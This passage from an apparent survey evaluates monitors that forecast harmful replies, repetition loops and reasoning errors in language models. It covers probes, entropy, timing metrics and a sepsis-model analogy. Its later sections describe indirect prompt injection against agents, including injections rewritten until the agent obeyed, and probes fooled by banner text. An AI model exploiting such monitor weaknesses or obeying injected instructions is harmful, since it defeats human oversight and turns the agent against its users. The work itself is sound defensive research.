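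A small experiment used the forecast to try to prevent harmful replies. For 25 prompts that had produced such replies, the system drew a new first token whenever the predicted risk was high. It found a low-risk start for 21 prompts, and 17 of the final replies were safe. But the experiment did not compare this method with drawing new tokens at random. Sampling alone can turn a harmful reply into a refusal, so some of the 17 might have been safe without ForeSight.

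### Forecasts from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models give a monitor more time because they may write thousands of tokens before replying. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared a probe on this reasoning with monitors that read it as text. They used open models that had lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them on mathematics and science problems. Every prompt was harmful, so a monitor could not succeed by telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

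They saved the hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning, compressed it to 50 numbers and trained a linear probe to predict whether the reply would be safe. The table shows F1 for identifying safe replies from s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after about 500 tokens of reasoning.

| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the known rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
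| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's own harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe was clearly better than the text-based monitors on this model. In a smaller test with 60 examples, it also did better than GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did slightly worse than those who had not (F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.57, respectively). Several students said the reasoning rarely made clear whether the response would be harmful. In one example, the model's reasoning described the request as illegal and concluded that it should not answer, but the model then gave harmful instructions.

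The probe's advantage was smaller on two models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It still had the highest F1 on both at its chosen threshold, but on the Llama version the best text classifier ranked the replies better, with a larger area under the precision–recall curve (61.1 against 54.2).

Chan and colleagues tested whether the probe could give early warning by applying it to unfinished reasoning. Its F1 for predicting the final reply rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The starting score was already well above guessing, so some harmful prompts were predictably more likely to get an answer than others. The later rise is better evidence that the probe tracks the model's decision as it develops.

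Predicting further ahead was harder. With 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning available, probes trained to look ahead had an F1 of 50 to 60 when the reply was 50 sentences away. With five sentences or fewer, F1 fell to 35 to 40. A probe trained only on complete reasoning did better on unfinished reasoning than the probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues infer that whether the model will comply is often determined early, unlike in the poorly aligned models in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*.

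These forecasts are made before the reply begins, so they meet the definition of early warning for harm in the reply. They would often be too late to warn of harm in the reasoning, which can also contain dangerous detail.

### Forecasting the next few tokens

A monitor can also try to predict when harmful text will start. *AERIC* (2026) does this for dialogue in which each sentence may sound polite or supportive while the advice as a whole becomes dangerous. Its probe combines three linear scores, all computed from hidden states that the model produces anyway:

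- **Hazard** estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. If harm starts at token 40, the training label is positive from token 24 to token 40 and negative elsewhere.
- **Support** rises when the reply looks like safe help, and counts against an alarm. It is there because a good reply to someone in distress can contain alarming words.
- **Drift** compares the current hidden state with a summary of the prompt. The training pairs safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, so the topic alone can't produce a high score.

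The monitor smooths the combined score g(t) over time:

m(t) = 0.3 × g(t) + 0.7 × m(t−1)

The threshold used for Qwen3-8B is 1.39. If the score jumped from 0 to 2 and stayed there, the smoothed values would be 0.60, 1.02, 1.31 and 1.52, so the fourth token would trigger an alarm.

The hazard labels came from FineHarm, a dataset of openly harmful replies with the harmful parts marked. Most of the other training data came from collections Anthropic had published. The researchers then tested the probe on two different kinds of data: DiaSafety, which contains conversations that are unsafe only in context, and a set of harmful and harmless personal advice.

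| Monitor | AUROC, DiaSafety | AUROC, Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 | 0.371 |

The probe transfers well for one with 387 trained parameters, though its lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream, a safety classifier that reads replies as they appear, is small and the confidence intervals overlap. But these AUROCs use the score at the end of the reply, so they measure how well the probe classifies a complete reply. The hazard score, the part trained to look ahead, had an AUROC of only 0.687 on Harmful Advice by itself. Adding the support score raised it to 0.843. Most of the success on that dataset therefore came from recognising safe advice, not from anticipating harm.

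A separate test measured how soon AERIC raised an alarm. The researchers chose the threshold that caught the most harmful replies while flagging at most 10% of safe ones in their original data. They then used 320 direct harmful requests from HarmBench, with Qwen3-8B writing the replies. AERIC had raised an alarm in 57.5% of cases by the eighth token, compared with 4.7% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. By the 64th token, the figures were 64.4% and 10.6%.

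These alarms come early, but they may not forecast harm. The test counted an alarm on any prompt as a success, whether or not the reply became harmful. The researchers had told the model not to refuse, but they didn't report how often it complied. Nearly 90% of AERIC's alarms came within eight tokens, which would also happen if it were mostly recognising harmful requests. The test included no harmless prompts, so the 10% false-alarm limit from the original data might not hold in this test.

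The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, has a more convincing test of forecasting. SingProbe reads hidden states from three layers and scores every token as the model writes. Most of its training data had only one label per reply, and treating every token in a harmful reply as harmful would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Training therefore gives more weight to the tokens with the highest risk scores, so a harmless opening has little influence when the reply later becomes harmful.

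The researchers took 500 prompts, each with the opening of a reply that was still safe, and recorded SingProbe's score at the end of the opening. They then had the model, Ling-3.0-flash, continue each reply eight times. Overall, 12% of continuations became unsafe. The rate was about 2% for openings with the lowest scores and 43% for those with the highest. Because all the openings were safe, the probe was not just detecting harm that had already appeared.

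The score may partly reflect the prompt, since 350 of the openings came from replies that had originally become unsafe and 150 from safe ones. A second experiment reduced this problem by using 16 prompts with safe openings that had led to both safe and unsafe continuations, and sampling 24 passages of 64 tokens to follow each. Without any selection, about 76% of further continuations were unsafe. Discarding the half of the passages with the highest scores lowered this to 53%, which was as good as discarding the half that had led to the most unsafe continuations. Discarding half at random made almost no difference. Some of the passages may already have contained harm, so this result probably reflects both predicting later harm and detecting harm already present.

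Standard tests of streaming monitors would not credit SingProbe for such forecasts. SingProbe's own benchmark labels every token before the harm as safe, so a high score just before the onset counts as a mistake. Its token-level AUROC of 0.960 on the manually checked version shows that SingProbe locates harmful text well, but a monitor designed to warn 20 tokens ahead would score worse. Measuring early warning requires scoring alarms relative to the onset, as PREWARN does.

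### Cost and errors while the model is writing

Both streaming probes add little delay. SingProbe increased the time per token by 0.18% to 0.45% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. AERIC increased the total time for short replies by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Reading hidden states is therefore fast enough to do at every token, while running a separate model that often is harder to justify.

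SingProbe performed worse on replies the model generated itself than on fixed benchmark replies. Its average F1 on fixed replies from eight benchmarks was 0.873, slightly above the 0.860 of the best separate safety classifier. F1 fell to 0.645 on replies generated by Ling-3.0-flash and to 0.473 on those from a smaller model, Ling-3.0-tiny. Much of the drop is probably because few of the generated replies were unsafe, so even a few false alarms lower F1 substantially. The labels were also less reliable, because they came from a majority vote of three other automated monitors. Still, 0.645 is a more realistic guide than 0.873 to the performance an operator would see.

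SingProbe falsely flagged an average of 0.01% of Ling-3.0-flash's replies across five collections of ordinary mathematics, programming, science and general questions. These questions are far from dangerous topics, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher for questions about medicine, security or crime.

### The comparison with entropy

None of these experiments tested token entropy as a baseline. Ashok and May came closest to studying uncertainty directly, but they treated it as the outcome to predict. Their probe forecast whether a reply's average surprise would be high or low, but it was confident enough to do so in only about 4% of cases.

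The MULI baseline in the ForeSight experiments is the nearest substitute for a direct test of entropy. It used the logits from which entropy is computed, and its average F1 on Llama was 54, compared with 73 for ForeSight. This suggests hidden states contain information about the coming reply that is hard to recover from the logits. But MULI was trained on a few hundred replies and might not have made the best use of the logits, so entropy could still have done better.

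SingProbe's false-alarm test more directly addresses whether a probe can distinguish difficult reasoning from a policy violation. The probe flagged none of Ling-3.0-flash's replies on two mathematics datasets and one programming dataset. A probe trained on harmful text can evidently avoid flagging difficult but harmless reasoning. A simple entropy threshold would have trouble doing this because high entropy is common in mathematical reasoning.

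A difficult task on a sensitive subject, such as a long and careful answer about drug interactions, would be a harder case. Chan and colleagues' design could compare the probe and entropy on equal terms, because every prompt is harmful and the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. Recording entropy at the end of the same sentences would show whether it adds anything to the probe.

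## Warning before the onset: a test on repetition loops

Few of the tests in the previous section measured how long before a failure the alarm came. De Negri and colleagues' PREWARN protocol measures this by comparing each alarm with the labelled onset of the failure. They tried it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase, sentence or pattern until it reaches the limit on response length.

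A repetition loop usually breaks no rule, so this experiment provides only indirect evidence about policy violations. But loops occur without anyone attacking the model, and people can agree fairly well on where they begin. The experiment also compares token entropy directly with hidden-state probes, a comparison the harm-forecasting experiments did not make.

### How PREWARN scores an alarm

PREWARN needs a monitor that scores every token, a validation set and a test set with labelled onsets, and a limit on errors, called the budget. For loops, the budget β is the largest share of healthy responses on which the monitor may raise an alarm. The evaluator sets the threshold to the lowest value for which

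(healthy validation responses with at least one alarm) / (all healthy validation responses) ≤ β

With a 5% budget and 1,000 healthy validation responses, this is the lowest threshold that triggers an alarm on at most 50 of them. For harmful text, missing a failure may be worse than a false alarm, so the evaluator could limit the share of missed failures instead.

The monitor then runs on the test set with the threshold fixed, and the evaluator compares its alarms with the onsets. In these four invented responses, the loop always begins at token 1,000:

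| Response | First alarm | Distance from onset | Flagged tokens among the 256 before the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | token 850 | −150 | 64 |
| B | token 960 | −40 | 32 |
| C | token 1,200 | +200 | 0 |
| D | none | – | 0 |

The main measures are:

- **Detection rate:** the share of loops that trigger an alarm at any point, here three of four.
- **Early-warning rate:** the share of those flagged loops whose first alarm comes before the onset, here two of three.
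- **Lead:** the median distance from the onset to the first alarm, here −40 tokens. A negative lead is a warning and a positive one is a detection.
- **Warning coverage:** the share of tokens flagged in the 256 positions before the onset, here 96 of 1,024, or 9.4%.

The early-warning rate leaves out response D, so a monitor that flags very few loops could still have a high rate. Warning coverage can rise because a monitor flags more tokens everywhere. De Negri and colleagues therefore also measure how many tokens the monitor flags before the 256-token window, and compare its early-warning rate with that of a random monitor. The random monitor flags each token with a fixed probability of about one in 10,000, chosen to meet the same false-alarm budget.

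### Loops in three open models

The experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that hit the limit, decided whether they had degenerated into a loop and quoted where the loop began. Human reviewers checked the test-set labels and confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops. They kept the exact onset for 92% of confirmed loops on Llama and 87% on Mistral, but only 74% on Apertus, where Claude had placed ten onsets 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Late labels make a monitor look better, because an alarm raised after the loop has begun can count as a warning. With the corrected labels, the main Apertus probe's warning coverage fell from 24% to 19%.

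The main probes are linear and read one layer of the model. De Negri and colleagues call them frozen because training them doesn't change the model's hidden states. They trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset, so the probes had to detect signs of a loop before any repetition appeared.

The entropy monitor averages token entropy H over a window of recent tokens and turns it into a score:

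s = 1 / (1 + average H)

The score is high when the model is confident, because models repeat themselves with high confidence. The jailbreak monitor SENTRY instead treats high uncertainty as a sign of danger.

The table shows results on the main test set with a 5% budget:

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Frozen probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before onset |
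| Apertus | Entropy | 0.997 | 100% | 11% | 536 after |
| Apertus | Random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 after |
| Llama | Frozen probe | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 137 before |
| Llama | Entropy | 0.966 | 84% | 12% | 964 after |
| Llama | Random alarms | 0.881 | 29% | 34% | 632 after |
| Mistral | Frozen probe | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 108 after |
| Mistral | Entropy | 0.993 | 97% | 8% | 496 after |
| Mistral | Random alarms | 0.903 | 35% | 17% | 1,254 after |

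The frozen probes warned of most loops on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral, the probe mainly detected loops rather than warning of them beforehand, although it still warned more often than random alarms did.

Entropy was a good classifier on all three models, but it was about as useful for early warning as flagging tokens at random. It gave early warning of 11%, 10% and 7% of all loops, compared with 8%, 10% and 6% for random alarms. Among only the loops each method detected, entropy's early-warning rate was even lower than that of random alarms, but this comparison is slightly unfair to entropy because random alarms missed about two-thirds of the loops.

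### Why AUROC hides the difference

Random alarms have AUROCs close to 0.9 because of response length. PREWARN calculates AUROC from the highest token score in each response, and a longer response has more chances to get a high score. If every token gets an independent random score, the highest score among n tokens exceeds the highest among m tokens with probability n/(n + m), so a 4,096-token loop would outrank a 500-token healthy response 89% of the time.

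A rule that raised an alarm only at the 4,096th token did better still, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model. It is useless as a warning, because by then the loop has used up all the available tokens.

De Negri and colleagues also rearranged the scores of real probes on Apertus to show how little AUROC depends on timing. With a 1% budget, the original probes had early-warning rates of 24% to 43%. When the researchers kept only the highest score in each response and set the rest to the minimum, the rates fell to between 1% and 2%. When they instead shuffled the scores among the response's tokens, the rates rose to between 95% and 96%. AUROC stayed the same in both cases because neither change affects the highest score.

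This also affects which probe a developer would choose. Across the layers of Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96, while warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. Among 27 probes trained in different ways, the ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage on the test set (Kendall's τ = 0.33). Ranking by warning coverage on validation data predicted the test ranking much better (τ = 0.94).

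### Why entropy falls too late

The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before anything has repeated. Suppose a model writes a 60-token paragraph and then repeats it until it reaches its output limit. The first copy is new text, so the model may be no more confident than usual. Entropy falls only once the second copy starts, because the model can then predict each token from the first copy.

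The averaging window adds a further delay. Suppose the model's entropy averages 0.40 nats in ordinary text and 0.05 in repeated text, and the alarm goes off when the average over 256 tokens falls to 0.10. The window must contain 220 repeated tokens before that happens. The first cycle adds another 60 tokens, so the alarm comes about 280 tokens after the onset.

A shorter window would react sooner, but healthy responses also contain short stretches of very confident text, such as fragments of code or formulas. A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging these makes the monitor miss most of the loop too. On validation data with a 1% budget, a 64-token window flagged 1.8% of the looping tokens on Apertus, and a 256-token window flagged 67%. The selected windows were therefore 256 or 512 tokens long.

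The surprise of the written tokens had the same problem, with early-warning rates of 5% to 13%. Two rules that measured how much recent text repeated earlier text did somewhat better, at 20% to 36%. But they used windows of at least 1,024 tokens, so they partly measured whether a response had been repetitive from the start.

These results rule out falling entropy as a useful early warning of loops in these models, at least with this method. They don't show whether entropy rises before a loop, because the monitor could only detect confidence. An evaluator could test this by reversing the score and calibrating it again.

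If the onset were the first repeated token instead of the start of the first cycle, every alarm in the example would gain 60 tokens of lead. The start of the first cycle is the stricter choice and is reasonable for stopping a loop before it begins, but an alarm during that cycle counts as late even though no text has repeated yet.

### A coming loop or a long response

On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probes flagged more tokens near the onset than earlier in the response. They flagged 19% of tokens in the 256-token window and 6% before it on Apertus, and 9% and 3% on Llama. On Mistral, the probe flagged 3% in the window and 5% before it, so there was no sign that it detected an approaching loop. Loops also tended to start earlier on Mistral, at a median of about token 410, compared with 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama, which left less text in which to raise a warning.

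Length is a possible confound on Apertus and Llama. Loops on these models typically began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do well partly by detecting that a response was long. The probes did flag more tokens in healthy responses as those responses grew longer.

A useful baseline would have been an alarm that goes off when a response passes a fixed length, calibrated to the same 5% budget. The rule that waits for token 4,096 doesn't test this, because it can never warn.

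The experiment includes some legitimate repetition. Reviewers overturned 17 of the judge's loop verdicts, mostly because the response was listing cases or searching through possibilities and still making progress. But De Negri and colleagues did not separately test whether the probes could distinguish this kind of repetition from a loop. The overall false-alarm rate could be 5% even if the rate on long searches was much higher.

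They also tried adapted probes, which add small sets of trainable weights to the layers below the probe. These weights would change the model's output if the model used them while writing, so an adapted probe has to process the text a second time. At the same layer, adaptation raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% on Apertus and from 9% to 49% on Llama. The early-warning rate rose much less, from 66% to 70% on Apertus and from 59% to 66% on Llama.

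Many of the new flags came long before the onset, in responses the frozen probe had often already flagged. On Apertus, the adapted probes flagged a larger share of these early tokens than of tokens at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy responses, which suggests they detected something besides length. On Llama, they flagged tokens in healthy responses at a similar rate once the responses were long enough, so length remains a plausible explanation.

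### Stricter budgets and unfamiliar prompts

A 5% limit on false alarms is loose when only 3% of responses loop, as on Apertus. The frozen probe gave early warning of about 76 loops in the test set, but it also raised false alarms on nearly 200 responses that did not loop. As a result, only about 28% of the alarms raised before any loop had begun were followed by a loop.

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
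|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 10% | 75% | 72% | 38% |

With a 1% budget, the frozen probes flagged 89% to 98% of loops, but the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models.

An earlier study, *Circular Reasoning* (2026), shows how much a loose threshold can help in predicting loops in reasoning models. It averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence, and its alarms came on average more than 40 sentences, or about 1,500 tokens, before the repetition. It caught 64% to 76% of loops in advance, but De Negri and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 24% to 34%. If three responses in 100 looped, even the best of these figures would mean about two correct warnings and 23 false alarms.

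The frozen probes' early-warning rates also fell on two kinds of prompt left out of their training, competitive programming and medical reasoning. The rates were 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The Apertus figure is based on only 24 loops, and the Mistral figure is below the 20% for random alarms.

The threshold may explain some of this drop. On these prompts, the probes raised false alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% budget. A lower threshold might have recovered some warnings, but an operator would need healthy responses from the new setting to choose that threshold.

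The adapted probes did better on average, but their performance could differ widely between subjects. On Llama, the adapted probe at its best layer warned before 95% of the flagged programming loops but only 2% of the flagged medical ones. Testing it only on programming would not have revealed its failure on medical questions.

### Timing in monitors of harmful text

Evaluators could also apply PREWARN to harmful text, but De Negri and colleagues have not yet done so. Existing tests of streaming monitors either measure timing in other ways or ignore it. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, ignores timing by counting a reply as flagged if a streaming monitor raises an alarm at any point.

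*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its Streaming Content Monitor read an average of 18% of a harmful reply's tokens before stopping it, and stopped over 80% of harmful replies within the first 30% of their tokens. Stopping early limits how much harmful text a user sees, but these figures don't establish whether the monitor stopped a reply before the harm began. Suppose it stops two 400-word replies at word 72, which is 18% of the way through. If harm begins at word 90 in one and word 10 in the other, the first stop is a warning and the second is a late detection.

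The monitor's design suggests that many of its stops come after the onset, because it stops a reply only once it has classified a set number of tokens, between one and ten, as harmful. It may sometimes react sooner. In one example, a reply described poaching as illegal and then turned to instructions with the word "However", which the monitor treated as a cue. Li and colleagues labelled harmful words in their data, so they could have measured the timing of alarms against the first labelled word. But the labels are approximate, because they mark every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence.

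The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does identify where the harm begins. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and the streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, raised its first alarm within that sentence in nearly 86% of them. An alarm before the sentence did not count as a hit. In about 67% of 569 examples that included a model's reasoning as well as its reply, the monitor detected unsafe content within 128 tokens.

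This scoring suits a monitor meant to find the point where text becomes unsafe. Zhao and colleagues built the monitor's training labels by sampling continuations from each point in a reply. They labelled a token unsafe only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also rated the text so far as unsafe. The second condition excludes the cases an early-warning monitor needs to learn, where the text is still harmless but will probably become unsafe.

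Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, instead trained their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the complete reply was likely to be. For each partial reply, they sampled 16 continuations from four models, scored the harmfulness of each complete reply from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target for that partial reply would be 0.75, even if it contained nothing harmful yet. StreamGuard reads only text, so it can monitor models whose hidden states are unavailable.

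In a test on the same 813 unsafe replies, an alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The largest StreamGuard model was on time for 92.6% of the replies and missed 4.9% completely. Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%.

An on-time alarm could still come after the user has read most of the unsafe sentence. The unsafe sentence came first in 91% of the replies, which left little or no harmless text before it where an alarm could occur. Only about 73 replies had an earlier sentence, and the on-time rate combines alarms in those earlier sentences with alarms in the unsafe one.

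All 813 replies were unsafe, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every reply would score 100%. StreamGuard was more selective, flagging only 4.5% of the harmless replies in a separate set designed to resemble unsafe ones. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the most harmful sampled continuation instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. Training a monitor to forecast harm is promising, but this test can't show how often StreamGuard's alarms came before the harm.

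The prompt probes of Ashok and May forecast before any harmful text appears, but only once per prompt, and they don't estimate when the harm will begin. A better test of a streaming monitor would use replies that become harmful only after several safe sentences, and replies to similar prompts that remain safe. SingProbe's experiment with safe openings comes closest, though it sampled continuations instead of comparing the timing of alarms with the onset of harm.

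### The same problem in sepsis prediction

Hospitals have had similar trouble with early-warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, widely used in the United States, calculates a risk score from a patient's records every 20 minutes. Its original version is a logistic regression.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay, much as PREWARN's AUROC takes the highest token score in each response. They then repeated the calculation using only scores from before certain events:

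| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

For the last row, Kamran and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that uses medical records can therefore raise its score because a clinician has already acted. Before clinicians placed an order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Less information is available early in a stay, which may also have contributed to the drop.

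The results are similar when alerts are timed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* examined 145,885 visits and found a median lead time of zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the model detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases.

As with loops, the result for sepsis prediction depends on which event counts as the onset. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that excluding scores made after clinicians ordered blood cultures and antibiotics did not lower AUROC under one common definition of sepsis. Excluding scores made after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75.

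A prediction model can also pass this kind of test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated the second version of Epic's model at four health systems. The model's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when measured against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, only slightly lower than against the sepsis criteria. In the cases it identified correctly, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

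## Probes that detect a state but miss the outcome

A probe may be almost perfect at recognising a condition that sometimes leads to failure, such as a mistake in the model's context, and still be useless for predicting whether the failure will follow. The activation score for reward hacking was close to its maximum in one model that never cheated. The loop probes of De Negri and colleagues could detect nearly all loops but did not warn of them in advance.

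### Detecting a planted error

Goel and colleagues studied this gap with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They presented the earlier steps to the model as its own work, and in some versions they replaced one answer with a wrong one. For example, if the first step was 4 × 3 = 12, the context might give 13, and the model would have to continue from there. Other planted errors used the wrong operation, the wrong unit, the wrong percentage (70% instead of 30%) or a value ten times too large.

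They trained a linear probe to tell corrupted contexts from correct ones, then tested whether it also predicted failure, defined as a wrong final answer to a problem the model solved when the context was correct. The table gives AUROCs for four small models, including one also run in a "thinking" mode that writes out reasoning first.

| Model | Probe, planted error | Probe, failure | Best uncertainty signal, planted error |
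|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.50 makes sense because the probe learned to recognise planted errors, and every context in the failure test contains one. Its scores there are nearly all high, which leaves little variation to distinguish errors that spread from errors the model recovers from.

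The failure test was also small. The reported accuracies fit a sample of 86 problems. The standard Qwen3-4B solved 25 of them with a correct context and 24 with a planted error. Problems that a model got wrong both times counted as non-failures, so each model had at most a few dozen failures and possibly far fewer. With ten failures among 86 problems, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.5 would be about ±0.19. The agreement between models makes it unlikely that the probes predict failure well, but the test could have missed a modest ability to do so.

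This probe was not trained on outcome labels, so the result does not show that hidden states lack information about the outcome. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that separates wrong reasoning from correct reasoning. The probe gave a score of 0.932 to a solution that used 30 instead of 7 for the days in a week, although the model had rated its own confidence at five out of five. But that probe scores reasoning that already contains the mistake, and it transfers poorly. After training on mathematics, its AUROC on commonsense questions was 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on those questions.

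It is also debatable what Goel and colleagues' probe detects. They argue that it recognises corruption in general, and it kept an AUROC above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of its training. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, a probe on the average of the token embeddings, before the model had processed them, reached about 0.91. The words and numbers alone must therefore be enough to identify many of the planted errors, perhaps because a value ten times too large looks out of place.

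### Uncertainty on the same problems

None of the six uncertainty signals had an AUROC above 0.70 for detecting a planted error. In the thinking variant, peak entropy had an AUROC of 0.308, which is below chance, because responses to corrupted contexts tended to have lower peaks. Reversing the score would give 0.692, about as good as any uncertainty signal in the experiment, but the operator would have to know to reverse it.

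The inversion may be weak evidence about thinking models in general. This variant solved only 12.8% of the clean problems and 1.2% of the corrupted ones, and its responses to the corrupted ones averaged about 90 tokens. That is very short for written reasoning, so a length limit may have cut off many responses before the answer.

Some of the other entropy results look like measurement problems. Peak entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on both Llama models, for planted errors and for failures, which is the result when every response has the same recorded value. The average surprise of the written tokens varied more, with AUROCs of 0.417 and 0.411 for predicting failure on the Llama models, so failing responses had, if anything, slightly lower surprise.

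Asking the models directly for their confidence was no better. When Goel and colleagues requested a score from 0 to 10, the answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rate was about the same at both.

### Answers rescued and answers broken

Goel and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that a sustained high probe score predicts failure better than a brief peak. They compared the peak score with persistence, the share of steps that score above the alarm threshold. For scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6, the peak is 0.9 and the persistence is 50%. Neither measure separated failures from recoveries in any model, which refutes the hypothesis.

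They then used the probe's alarm to trigger one of three corrections. Reprompting adds an instruction to recheck the work. Replacement makes the model recompute the previous step. Branch-and-pick samples several versions of the current step and keeps the one with the lowest probe score. The table shows how many wrong answers each correction fixed and how many right answers it made wrong on Qwen2.5-3B.

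| Planted error | Problems | Reprompting | Replacement | Branch-and-pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 rescued, 0 broken | 7 rescued, 1 broken | 0 rescued, 0 broken |
| Off by one | 13 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 2, 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 0, 0 | 5, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Wrong percentage | 11 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 1 |
| All | 65 | 0, 0 | 21, 16 | 4, 1 |

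According to the paper's abstract, reprompting broke answers about as often as it rescued them, but in these results it changed nothing. Replacement helped with wrong units, but otherwise it was about as likely to break an answer as to rescue it. On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick rescued four answers and broke none, which is encouraging but too few to call it safe, and it used roughly ten times as much computation. All 65 problems had planted errors, so the results don't show how often a false alarm would break the answer to a clean problem.

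Replacement also lowered the probe's score without a matching improvement in the answers. The probe flagged 96–100% of corrupted problems before replacement and only 32–39% afterward. An operator watching the score would have greatly overestimated how well the correction worked.

### Recognising an attack without resisting it

Agents show a similar gap under indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts not used in training.

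In a harder test, an AI model repeatedly rewrote the injected text, and the researchers kept versions that made the agent obey. The probe on Qwen3-8B still detected the injections with an AUROC of 0.999. Qwen3-8B's hidden states contained clear evidence of the attack while the agent was carrying it out.

Such a probe can still be useful if responding to an unnecessary alarm does little harm. When the alarm fired, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage about ignoring injected instructions at the start of the agent's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of difficult attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the agent completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 65.6% without the defence. Inserting the passage at every turn stopped about as many attacks but lowered ordinary task completion to 54.3%. The probe helped mainly by avoiding insertions in healthy runs, which did not require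 predicting whether the agent would obey the injected instructions.

A probe can also reach a high AUROC by detecting something other than the attack. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on an agent that reads web pages from screenshots. The probe distinguished pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. But its AUROC for distinguishing malicious banners from banners with gibberish of the same length was 0.489.

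The probe distinguished malicious banners from plain coloured rectangles with an AUROC of 0.990, and from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718. It was therefore probably detecting the presence of text in a banner more than its meaning, though 20 test cases are too few to rule out some sensitivity to meaning. Dong and colleagues' larger training sets make such shortcuts less likely, but their main test compared injected text with no injected text. Comparing injected text with harmless instructions in the same places would be a stricter test.

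### Tool errors under adversarial conditions

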